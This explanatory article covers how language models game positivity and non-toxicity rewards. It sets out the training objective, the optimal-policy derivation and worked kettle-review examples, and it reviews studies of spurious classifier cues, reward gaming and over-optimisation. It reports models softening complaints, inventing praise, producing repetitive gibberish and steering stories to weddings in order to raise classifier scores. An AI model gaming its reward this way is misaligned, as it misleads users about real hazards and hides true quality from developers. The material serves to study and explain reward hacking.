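# How language models game rewards for positive or non-toxic wording

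## What is a positivity or non-toxicity reward?

A positivity reward is a score for how positive the tone of a language model's output is, and developers train the model to raise it. A non-toxicity reward instead scores how unlikely readers are to find the text rude, hateful or abusive. Either score usually comes from a classifier, a second and often much smaller model that labels text. Developers use these rewards to make models more pleasant or less offensive, but a model can often raise its score by changing its wording while the content stays as negative, harmful or inaccurate as it was.

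Suppose an online shop wants a model that summarises customer reviews, and its developers reward the model whenever a sentiment classifier calls the summary positive. The model receives an angry review of a kettle. The handle came off on the second day, boiling water burned the customer's hand, support ignored three emails, and the customer tells everyone to stay away. An accurate summary is negative, so it gets a low score, and training makes summaries like it rarer. A summary that praises the kettle gets a high score, and one that mentions the handle and the emails in cheerful language quite possibly does too. The classifier receives only the summary, so the score doesn't depend on what the customer wrote.

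### The training loop

Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial from a company that hosts open models, shows the procedure at about its smallest. It trains GPT-2, an early language model, to write favourable film reviews. Each round has four steps:

1. **Prompt.** The program draws a prompt from a data set. In the tutorial this is the first two to eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real film review. For the shop's summariser it would be the whole kettle review.
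2. **Sampled text.** The model continues the prompt, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. The same prompt therefore gives different texts on different tries.
3. **Score.** A classifier reads the result and returns a number. The tutorial's classifier gives "this movie was really bad!!" a positivity score of −2.73 and "this movie was really good!!" a score of 2.56.
4. **Update.** An algorithm adjusts the model so that texts which scored better than expected become more probable, and texts which scored worse become less so.

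The run takes about two hours on one graphics processor. On a sample of 16 prompts, the average score rose from 0.16 before training to 1.69 after. The model receives one score per text and no definition of positivity, and the update makes whatever appeared in high-scoring texts more likely.

Any model whose score drives the update in this way is a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard version of the method, developers train the reward model on human choices. People compare answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. A sentiment classifier can take the place of this reward model. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as reinforcement learning without a human in the loop, since an existing classifier supplies the score.

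Before the loop starts, developers usually train the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good examples, such as reviews paired with human-written summaries. They then keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and use it to measure how far the reward has moved the model.

The classic choice for the update step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the version of the model that generated the sample. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin (20% in the tutorial) in the direction the score favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. This limits how much any single batch of samples can change the model.

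Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. If a classifier determines which answers are preferred, the model still learns to produce text the classifier scores highly, as it would with PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For their sentiment experiment, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings and used a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred continuation in each pair.

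### What the training maximises

Both methods aim at the same quantity, the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model behind:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the prompt, y the text, r the score, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over texts that the trained model writes, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give each text. It is zero when the models agree and grows when the trained model often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

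This form of the set-up dates back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). In one experiment, the reward was the log odds that a text is a positive review, according to a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. The paper gives three purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the model within the range of texts where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, it is also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the reward covers only style.

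In the kettle example, if the classifier scores only the summary, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that ties the summary to the review. The penalty favors a summary about a broken kettle only because the reference model tends to write one, and a high enough classifier score can outweigh the penalty.

How easily it can do so follows from a result that Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO. The model that exactly maximises the objective gives each text a probability proportional to

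π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to write an accurate kettle summary as a rosy one, and the two summaries' scores differ by about 5.3, as the scores of the tutorial's two film sentences do. With β at 2, the accurate summary is still about seven times as likely as the rosy one. With β at 1, the rosy one is twice as likely, and with β at 0.5 it is nearly 400 times as likely. These inputs are illustrative, and real training only approximates this optimum. For a given β, the formula depends only on the score and how likely the reference model was to write each summary, so a larger β preserves accuracy only to the extent that the reference model was accurate.

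### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The classifier's score is a proxy, a number that training optimises in place of what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true objective and the proxy the "proxy gap". Every proxy has such a gap, but it does little damage when no model is being trained to raise the score, because a high score and real quality tend to go together on ordinary text.

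Goodhart's law is popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. In the training loop, the regularity is that cheerful reviews usually come from satisfied customers. The update step, repeated thousands of times, pushes the model toward whatever raises the score most easily.

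Reward hacking occurs when a model raises the proxy without achieving what the proxy was meant to measure, or at the expense of it. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy makes expected performance on the true objective strictly worse. Under the broad definition, a summary that makes the same negative points in more positive words is reward hacking if the score rises and nothing else improves. Under the strict one, someone must also be worse off, such as a shopper who overlooks a reported burn because of the new wording. The broad definition suits this topic better, because an experimenter can often show that the content did not improve long before anyone can show harm. Neither definition requires intent, since the update rule depends only on some wordings scoring higher than others.

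Early in training, a higher score may well bring better text, but past some point the score often keeps rising while quality falls. Training beyond that point is over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised summariser can still get high scores from the classifier on new reviews, because it has learned to raise a score that doesn't quite match quality.

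### Three targets behind one score

What was the target supposed to be? A designer who rewards positivity or non-toxicity might want any of three things:

- **Positive content:** the text reports good news, or makes a favourable judgement.
- **Harmlessness:** the text does not insult, mislead or endanger anyone.
- **Faithfulness:** the summary agrees with its source in facts, emphasis and tone.

A faithful summary should preserve the tone of its source. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that summarisation research has paid less attention to tone than to choosing the right content and getting the facts right. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), by the same group, treats the source's sentiment as something a faithful summary has to convey. If readers of summarised product reviews cannot tell a furious customer from a mildly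 disappointed one, they have lost information, even if every fact in the summary is right. In other settings a neutral tone may be justified, since a newsroom may have good reasons to want a calm summary of a heated speech.

Four possible summaries of the kettle review show how the three targets differ. The last column gives the scores typical classifiers would probably return.

| Summary | Positive content? | Harmless? | Faithful? | Likely scores |
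|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The handle broke on day two and burned the buyer; support never replied." | No | Yes | Yes | Sentiment low, toxicity low |
| "A lovely kettle that this buyer is delighted with." | Yes | No, it hides a burn hazard | No | Sentiment high, toxicity low |
| "A charming kettle with a delightfully detachable handle and a wonderfully relaxed support team." | No | Doubtful | Some of the facts, none of the tone | Sentiment high, toxicity low |
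| "Only a moron would buy this junk." | No | No, it insults readers | Some of the anger, none of the facts | Sentiment low, toxicity high |

Both misleading summaries get a better sentiment score than the accurate one. The toxicity score flags the insult, as intended, but does not distinguish the accurate summary from the two that leave out the burn.

When a review is positive, the three targets don't conflict, because a positive summary of it is also harmless and faithful. That summary also scores well. Developers who test their summariser mostly on positive reviews will therefore see the score and all three targets rise together, and may reasonably conclude that the score measures whichever target they had in mind.

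Detoxification systems, which rewrite abusive text to remove the abuse but keep the meaning, show a similar separation between non-toxicity and quality. *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on two automatic measures, the share of rewrites that a classifier accepts as non-toxic and the similarity in meaning to the original. A system named DetoxLLM reached 95.4% on non-toxicity, close to the 95.5% for human rewrites, but its similarity score was only 59, against 77 for the human rewrites. (DetoxLLM had learned from different data, which may have hurt its performance.) Another system, YOPO, kept far more of the meaning, with a similarity score of 89, but passed the toxicity check only 82% of the time. Someone using the toxicity classifier alone would rank DetoxLLM with the human writers and miss the loss of meaning. Yu and colleagues used a reward that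 adds a weighted probability that the output is non-toxic to its similarity to the original. This reward covers both goals, although the similarity score is also a proxy.

### Why developers use classifiers anyway

Developers use automated scoring mostly because human judgement is so expensive. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, while a judgement by a leading AI model costs under a cent. A small classifier that runs on the developer's own machine costs even less. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled texts in each full training run, far too many to pay people to read. Learning a reward model from human choices requires far fewer human judgements, around 5,000 comparisons for their style tasks, but developers still have to collect those comparisons before training can begin.

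Ready-made classifiers are also easy to find. *Taken out of context* (2023), a study of situational awareness, uses the film-review classifier from Hugging Face's tutorial as part of its reward, with sentiment serving only as a convenient training target. For toxicity, many researchers use Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores any text between 0 and 1. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) and *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) both use it to measure their results and count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

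On ordinary text, automatic judgements are often good. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports that language models reliably separate toxic from benign sentences in a standard labelled collection. Quality varies, though, and Rafailov and colleagues moved to a larger sentiment classifier after finding the default one's rewards somewhat inaccurate. Human judgements are also inconsistent. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four continuations, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment, where guessing would give 25%. Many of those continuations were close calls, but a developer who sees such figures may understandably prefer a classifier, which gives the same text the same score each time.

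Developers check this agreement by comparing classifier and human labels on text that nobody wrote to score well. This is a weakness because the training loop then produces text selected by its score. If the classifier relies on particular words, a fault that *DSCD* (2025) finds in a widely used type of toxicity classifier, the loop will teach the model to rely on them too.

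## Why can wording alone earn the reward?

A sentiment or toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, and its training doesn't distinguish words that make a text positive from words that merely turn up in positive texts. For example, the simplest kind of classifier multiplies the count of each word in a text by a weight for that word, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training sets the weights so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Any word that is more frequent under one label improves the match, so it gets a weight regardless of why it is more frequent.

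In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted such a classifier to sentences from film reviews. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received large positive weights, but so did "Spielberg", because reviewers tend to like Steven Spielberg's films. "Seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, received a larger negative weight than "failure". Toxicity classifiers can similarly learn to associate the names of ethnic groups with toxicity. Harassers target those groups, so comments that mention them are toxic more often than average.

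Some words that tend to appear with a label also help determine it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, a 2022 analysis of cause and effect in text classification, contrasts "Titanic", which has no effect on a review's sentiment, with "not", which even a human reader needs to judge the sentiment but which doesn't settle it alone. Cheerful adjectives in a summary are more like "not" than "Titanic", because they affect the summary's sentiment without settling it.

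Newer classifiers process words in context, which should make them harder to fool, but the evidence differs by task. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one language model propose surface cues and kept the cues that tracked a label. Another language model then rewrote texts to remove each cue while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability changed, it had relied on that cue. On toxicity, both classifiers they tested relied on all ten cues, six of which involved words for demographic groups. On sentiment, none of the 13 cues they could test had a significant effect. The sentiment result is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run of one model, but they plausibly explain it by noting that sentiment words express a text's sentiment, so a classifier should use them.

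A sentiment reward can be unsafe even when its classifier is correct. "A delightful kettle" is a positive text, so a classifier is right to call it positive, even if the review was furious. A more accurate classifier would leave the model fewer errors to exploit, but it would still reward this kind of misrepresentation.

Reward models that learn from human preferences have related weaknesses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as constant as they could. They then compared four reward models' choices with those of human judges. Across the five features, having the feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' preference (+0.36). For vagueness, the reward models' choices differed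 from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. This matters for summaries because a vague phrase such as "some buyers may experience minor issues" is also gentler than "it leaks".

*WorldPM*, a 2025 study of how preference models scale, found that models relied less on style as they and their data sets grew, though they still relied on it more than people did. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit to how much more data can help. It finds that a simplified model trained with DPO can learn to favor an irrelevant feature either because preferred answers have more of it on average or because it tends to occur together with features that people do care about. Both are properties of the population that the comparisons come from, so collecting more comparisons from that population doesn't remove them. The two findings are compatible if larger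 models trained on more data match the patterns in their labels more closely, including the unwanted ones.

### Three causes of misplaced reward

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar et al., 2022) describes three ways a learned reward can come to give high scores to bad text. With label noise, annotators mislabel a whole group of examples in the same direction. With a naturally occurring spurious correlation, the labels are right but correlate with an irrelevant or insufficient feature. With covariate shift, the model being trained produces text unlike anything in the reward model's own training data, so the score could be anything. The experiments don't use a sentiment or toxicity classifier, so they provide evidence about the general mechanism rather than about positivity rewards in particular.

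Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a text task so they could control the conditions exactly. A valid grid has 81 numbers, with no repeats in any row, column or three-by-three box. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 numbers and writes the rest. The reward is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid. A program can check every grid, so the true quality is always known.

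**Label noise.** The classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid (0.05% of the whole set), and these were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers then tried. A generator trained only to imitate the positive examples completed 74.7% of grids correctly. With reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 out of 1, but about 85% of the outputs ended in 7 and the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout.

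Slides for the 2023 conference presentation of the work include a more familiar example, in which careless annotators mark everything containing "according to Wikipedia" as truthful. A sentiment data set could have the same fault if annotators mistook a recognisable style of sarcastic praise for sincere praise.

In the next experiment, every label was correct, but the data contained a naturally occurring spurious correlation. There were 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, and the last nine numbers contained a repeat in 99.9% of the invalid ones. Having no repeat there is necessary for a valid grid but far from sufficient. The classifier labeled 99.9% of held-out grids correctly. During the first 1,500 steps of training, the generator wrote about 133,000 outputs without such a repeat, and 92.8% of them were wrong. The wrong ones earned an average reward of 0.983, against 0.999 for the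 correct ones, so the reward gave almost no advantage to correct grids.

In machine translation, one such flaw arose without anyone planting it. Experts had marked the errors in a collection of Chinese-to-English translations, and a reward model learned to predict whether each token was error-free. The ellipsis ("...") appeared in only 0.3% of examples, according to a talk on the work by co-author He He (2023), but the experts had marked 98.3% of its occurrences as error-free. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The translator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 during it.

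In another run, the model favoured "conduct", which made up 0.01% of all tokens, with about 95% of its occurrences marked error-free. In a sentence about countries reporting Zika transmission, the model wrote that the countries were "able to conduct the evidence". In a further run, it overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing one such token would lead the model to another, perhaps one that is harder to spot. Developers still mostly identify and correct exploited features one at a time, and have studied length the most, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a 2026 paper on a stylistic habit of language models. A token-by-token audit of the reward model can reveal some of these features before training starts.

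**Covariate shift.** A classifier scores any text, even text too different from its training data for it to judge reliably. In the third Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier scored 96.5% on held-out grids, which also ended in 1. When Pang and colleagues gave it invalid grids, it wrongly accepted 0.1% of those ending in 1 and 65.9% of those ending in other digits. The generator's average reward again rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

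They found a similar gap in BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. A German-to-English translator trained with BLEURT as its reward improved its test score from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long inputs became more and more repetitive as training continued. BLEURT gave an average score of 42.7 to heavily repetitive translations (those in which over 40% of three-token sequences were repeats) and 42.3 to translations with few repeats. Only 0.02% of the translations in BLEURT's training data were that repetitive, so it had almost no examples from which to learn to score them lower.

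A shop that scores its summaries with a classifier trained on customer reviews can have the same problem. During training, the summariser might start describing a leak in a promotional tone, which customers seldom do, so the classifier would have seen few examples of it.

Pang and colleagues aimed only to show that gaming can happen, and their experiments establish this. They used small models, and for the Sudoku runs they picked the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming. They trained with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, and argue that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect the conclusion, because any algorithm that succeeds in raising the reward will also raise it where the reward is wrong.

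### Why high test accuracy does not protect the reward

A classifier's accuracy is an average over a fixed collection of texts, but during training it scores texts written by the generator. In the label-noise experiment, a classifier that is wrong about all 500 mislabelled grids in a million is still right about the other 99.95%. Once 85% of the generator's outputs end in 7, the same error affects most of what it writes, even though the classifier's accuracy on the original data hasn't changed. The generator has shifted toward outputs that the classifier misjudges because they earn more reward.

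The direction of the error matters too. As He He points out in a talk, the developer loses some good outputs when a reward model underrates good text, but overrating bad text creates a loophole. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors, or show whether they are random or all share a feature that a generator can learn to produce, such as a final 7.

Testing on new examples is of limited help because they usually come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same accompanying words. Wang and Culotta separated test sentences in which such a word points to the right label (praise that mentions Spielberg) from those in which it misleads (criticism that mentions him), then removed the accompanying words from the classifier step by step. On the misleading sentences, its ability to rank positive above negative improved by up to 20% for film reviews and 30%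 for e-book reviews, but on the helpful ones it fell by about 20%. The helpful sentences were more numerous, so overall performance fell, and a developer who went by that measure would choose a classifier that still uses "Spielberg".

A better test uses examples in which the correlation fails. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a 2026 study of unwanted habits in language models, tests a link between the word "ambiance" and positive ratings using 4,279 reviews that go against the pattern. But someone has to suspect the word before they can design such a test.

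Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained models against many reward models in a synthetic setting. They found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained on it, but reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different results. *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, found that its top scorers often failed to improve a language model when the two had started from different base models. The benchmark measures how well a reward model ranks a given set of answers, but the language model writes different ones during training.

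### Deriving the optimal policy

Bad text can score well, and the first section's formula for the optimal model gives how much of it idealised training will produce. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula in full in a few lines. (A "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, seen as a set of probabilities over outputs.)

Fix one prompt, say one review, and write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to summary y. The reward term and the KL penalty in the objective are both averages over the model's own outputs, so they fit in a single sum:

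J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now define a candidate solution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all summaries, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of π\*:

r(y) = β · log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

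J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term doesn't depend on π, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*, which proves the formula.

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and the 2026 mathematical paper *Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model provides the prior probabilities, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the trained model is the result of updating the prior on that evidence.

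Without the penalty, a model maximizes its reward by putting all the probability on whichever text scores highest, so it loses its variety even if the reward measures quality perfectly. In a well-known example of lost variety, a model that OpenAI trained on positive sentiment steered story after story to a wedding party. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that when the penalty's weight, β, is small but positive, the probability gathers on the highest-scoring texts among those that the reference model can produce at all.

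Comparing two summaries a and b removes Z, which nobody can compute for real language because it runs over every possible text:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

As β shrinks, the first factor in this ratio stays the same but the second grows exponentially, so the higher-scoring summary eventually becomes the more likely of the two. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, uses the ratio to explain that training goes wrong when the proxy ranks a pair in the opposite order from true quality.

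### A worked example: the leaking kettle

Suppose a customer writes that a new kettle leaks all over the worktop and that the seller refuses a refund. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model can write only three summaries:

- **Faithful:** "The kettle leaks, and the seller refuses to give a refund."
- **Softened:** "A smart-looking kettle that could seal a little better, from a seller with a firm returns policy."
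- **Invented praise:** "A wonderful kettle from a seller who couldn't be more helpful."

A reader who knows to look for both complaints can still find them in the softened summary. The reward is a sentiment classifier's probability that the summary is positive. The numbers are invented, except those calculated from them with the formula.

| | Faithful | Softened | Invented praise | Average score |
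|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | |
| Probability in the reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probability after training, β = 1 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Probability after training, β = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Probability after training, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In the last row, dividing the rewards by 0.1 gives 1, 6 and 9.5. The weights are then 0.90 · e¹ ≈ 2.4 for the faithful summary, 0.09 · e⁶ ≈ 36.3 for the softened summary, and 0.01 · e^9.5 ≈ 133.6 for the invented praise. Dividing each weight by their total, about 172.4, gives the probabilities in the table.

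From the top of the table to the bottom, the average score rises from 0.15 to 0.86, while the chance of a faithful summary drops from 90% to about 1%. On a chart of the reward, this would look like a very successful training run. The optimiser also worked correctly, because the model that praises leaking kettles is better by the objective the developers wrote. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is about 0.35, which reduces that model's score from 0.86 to 0.51, while an unchanged model would score 0.15.

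By the ratio formula, the softened summary becomes more likely than the faithful one once β falls below about 0.22. Invented praise becomes more likely than the faithful summary below about 0.19, but it overtakes the softened one only below about 0.16. Between about 0.22 and 0.16, then, the most likely output is the softened summary, which keeps the facts and changes the wording. It scores less than invented praise, but the reference model was nine times as likely to write it, so its KL penalty is smaller. With other numbers, the softened summary might never be the most likely. But moderate optimization pressure will favour rewording whenever it is much more likely than fabrication under the reference model and earns a good part of the same reward.

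These β values are specific to the example's reward scale, because the formula depends only on the reward divided by β. A classifier with scores from 0 to 10 would produce the last row at β = 1. It is therefore hard to tell from a published β alone how strongly a training run pushed the model toward higher reward.

Some developers also reset the reference during training, replacing it with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β/k, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Ten rounds at the harmless-looking β of 1 would therefore take the kettle summariser to the bottom row. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β led to matching scores from the reward model, but true quality was significantly higher with resets.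 The formula doesn't explain this difference because it only describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. Actual runs can reach the same score by different paths and with different text.

### What would break the argument

The argument holds only if the reward ranks a gamed summary above a faithful one and the reference model sometimes writes the gamed summary. A developer could try to remove either condition.

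Giving the reward model the review as well as the summary repairs the ranking only if the review changes which summary scores best. Suppose the developer subtracts the review's sentiment from the summary's, hoping to stop a cheerful summary of a furious review from getting full marks. The reward for every summary of that review changes by the same amount, the normalizing constant Z cancels the change, and the trained model is the same as before. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding a quantity to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged if that quantity depends only on the prompt.

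By contrast, penalising the distance between the summary's sentiment and the review's, in either direction, favours the faithful summary. If the classifier gives the kettle review 0.05 and the reward is 1 minus the distance, the faithful summary scores 0.95, the softened one 0.45 and the invented praise 0.10. At β = 0.1, the faithful summary has a probability above 99.9%. But this reward is also a proxy. An angry summary about a broken toaster would match the review's tone just as well, and the toy example excludes it only because the list of possible summaries is so short.

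A reward can check a summary's content against the source and still fail. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser to write one summary that is faithful to every article in a cluster. Their reward was a classifier that read an article and the summary and judged whether the summary was faithful to the article, with 79% accuracy on held-out pairs. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long, but after the summariser was trained, more than 90% of its summaries were at most two tokens long. A nearly empty summary contradicts nothing, so it is arguably faithful, but it is useless. Checking against the source ruled out invented positive content, but the model could still score well through covariate shift, by writing summaries unlike those the classifier had been trained on.

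The other condition concerns the reference model. If it gives a text a probability of exactly zero, the formula keeps that text at zero for every β. A tiny probability offers weaker protection. Suppose the reference model writes the softened summary and the invented praise only once in a million times each. At β = 0.1, this raises the trained model's share of faithful summaries from 1% to 99.5%, but at β = 0.05 the model writes the invented praise 96% of the time. The β at which one summary becomes more likely than another depends on the logarithm of their reference probabilities, so making praise ten thousand times rarer lowers the threshold only from about 0.19 to about 0.06.

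Real training probably favors rare texts less than the formula predicts, because a text has to be sampled before an update can reinforce it. A summary with a one-in-a-million probability would appear about twice in the two million texts that Ziegler and colleagues sampled for a full run. Outright fabrication may be that rare in a careful reference model, but softening probably isn't, because people often soften bad news and a model trained on their writing will too. Softening can also happen in small steps, with "leaks" becoming "can leak" and then "could seal a little better", and each step may be fairly likely under the reference model.

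## What happens when a model is trained hard on sentiment or tone?

In the kettle example, moderate optimisation favours softened wording and strong optimisation favours invented praise. The strong case occurred in practice when researchers accidentally over-optimised an OpenAI model against its sentiment reward, and it steered story after story to a wedding party. The turn to a wedding usually made sense within the story, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story, also about a wedding party.

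This account is second-hand. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, told it to another researcher, who later posted the gist online. No samples, scores or training settings came with it, so outsiders can't check how strong the KL penalty was or look inside the model, as others have since done with GPT-2. The team had also tested the model only on openings from a collection of fiction.

A comment in the same online discussion suggests that the weak sentiment predictor used for the reward was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, which made a wedding the best-scoring ending for any story. By the formula for the optimal model, even a little extra confidence can produce this result. Suppose the reward is the classifier's log odds, and a wedding scores 6 while a soldier's safe return scores 5. As probabilities these are 99.8% and 99.3%, and a reader would call both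 endings happy. With β at 0.2, the one-point difference multiplies the odds of the wedding over the safe return by e⁵, or about 148. If the reward were the probability itself, the two endings would differ by only 0.004, and training at the same β would barely change the odds.

The classifier also scores each text separately, so the model gets as much reward for the twentieth wedding story as for the first, even though a person reading all twenty would soon tire of weddings. A summariser that OpenAI over-optimised against human preferences similarly settled on a single template.

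The wedding model changed the content of its stories as well as their wording. The endings were happy, so if the designers wanted only positive content, they got it, though the stories became less varied. A model can do this in fiction without getting any facts wrong, but a summariser that added a wedding to a product complaint would be fabricating. The case is therefore decent, if anecdotal, evidence that a sentiment reward can dominate a model's output, but it is little help in estimating how often a model will keep the facts and change only the tone.

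### Sentiment training in 2019

Christiano also co-wrote the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which did publish samples. In its sentiment task, GPT-2 received a 32- to 64-token excerpt from a book and added 24 more tokens. The classifier trained on Amazon reviews then scored the whole passage.

Without a KL penalty, the model wrote the same thing after every excerpt printed in the paper: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's average score for its output corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding a bonus for variety produced more varied gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly") with about the same score. The classifier had presumably seen few reviews like these, so this is a case of covariate shift. The wedding stories were readable, so something, perhaps a KL penalty, probably kept that model closer to ordinary prose.

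With the penalty, the model wrote grammatical continuations, but some sound like customer reviews. One continuation of a passage about a local politician ends "I love that story. You should read it again." In an adventure story, a character says "I love this whole room."

Ziegler and colleagues compared this model with one trained on 5,000 human choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation. For 77% of 1,024 excerpts, at least two of the three labellers preferred the model trained on human choices. So the classifier's score was a poor substitute for people's judgement even when positivity was the only goal. The size of the gap is less certain, because the labellers came from the same service that supplied the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a comparison favours a model that fits the labellers' habits.

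The human-trained model also repeated itself. Seven of its nine sample continuations for three excerpts in the paper mention a smile, compared with none of the nine from the model before reward training. Nine samples are too few to prove much, and a smile is a fair response to a request for something happy, but the repetition looks like a mild version of the wedding party example.

A coding error once flipped the sign of the reward and, through a second effect, the sign of the KL penalty. Training then pushed the model toward text that would get the lowest ratings while keeping it close to natural language, so its output stayed fluent even though the reward was wrong. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had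 finished.

In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 human comparisons, and the summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. The copied summaries were mostly accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news, against 6 of 30 for each before training). In this case, exploiting the labellers' shortcut made the summaries more accurate because the shortcut, unlike a sentiment score, depended on the source text.

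### The over-optimisation curve

Ziegler and colleagues also plotted the sentiment reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. As the model moved farther from the reference, its reward rose and its text became less natural. At a given divergence, a model trained on two million samples earned much less reward than the optimal-model formula allows. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the formula roughly predicts the result of prolonged training.

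Measuring how quality changes during training takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) got them from a model instead of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

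They optimised the proxy score using PPO, mostly with no KL penalty, and using best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers without further training, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

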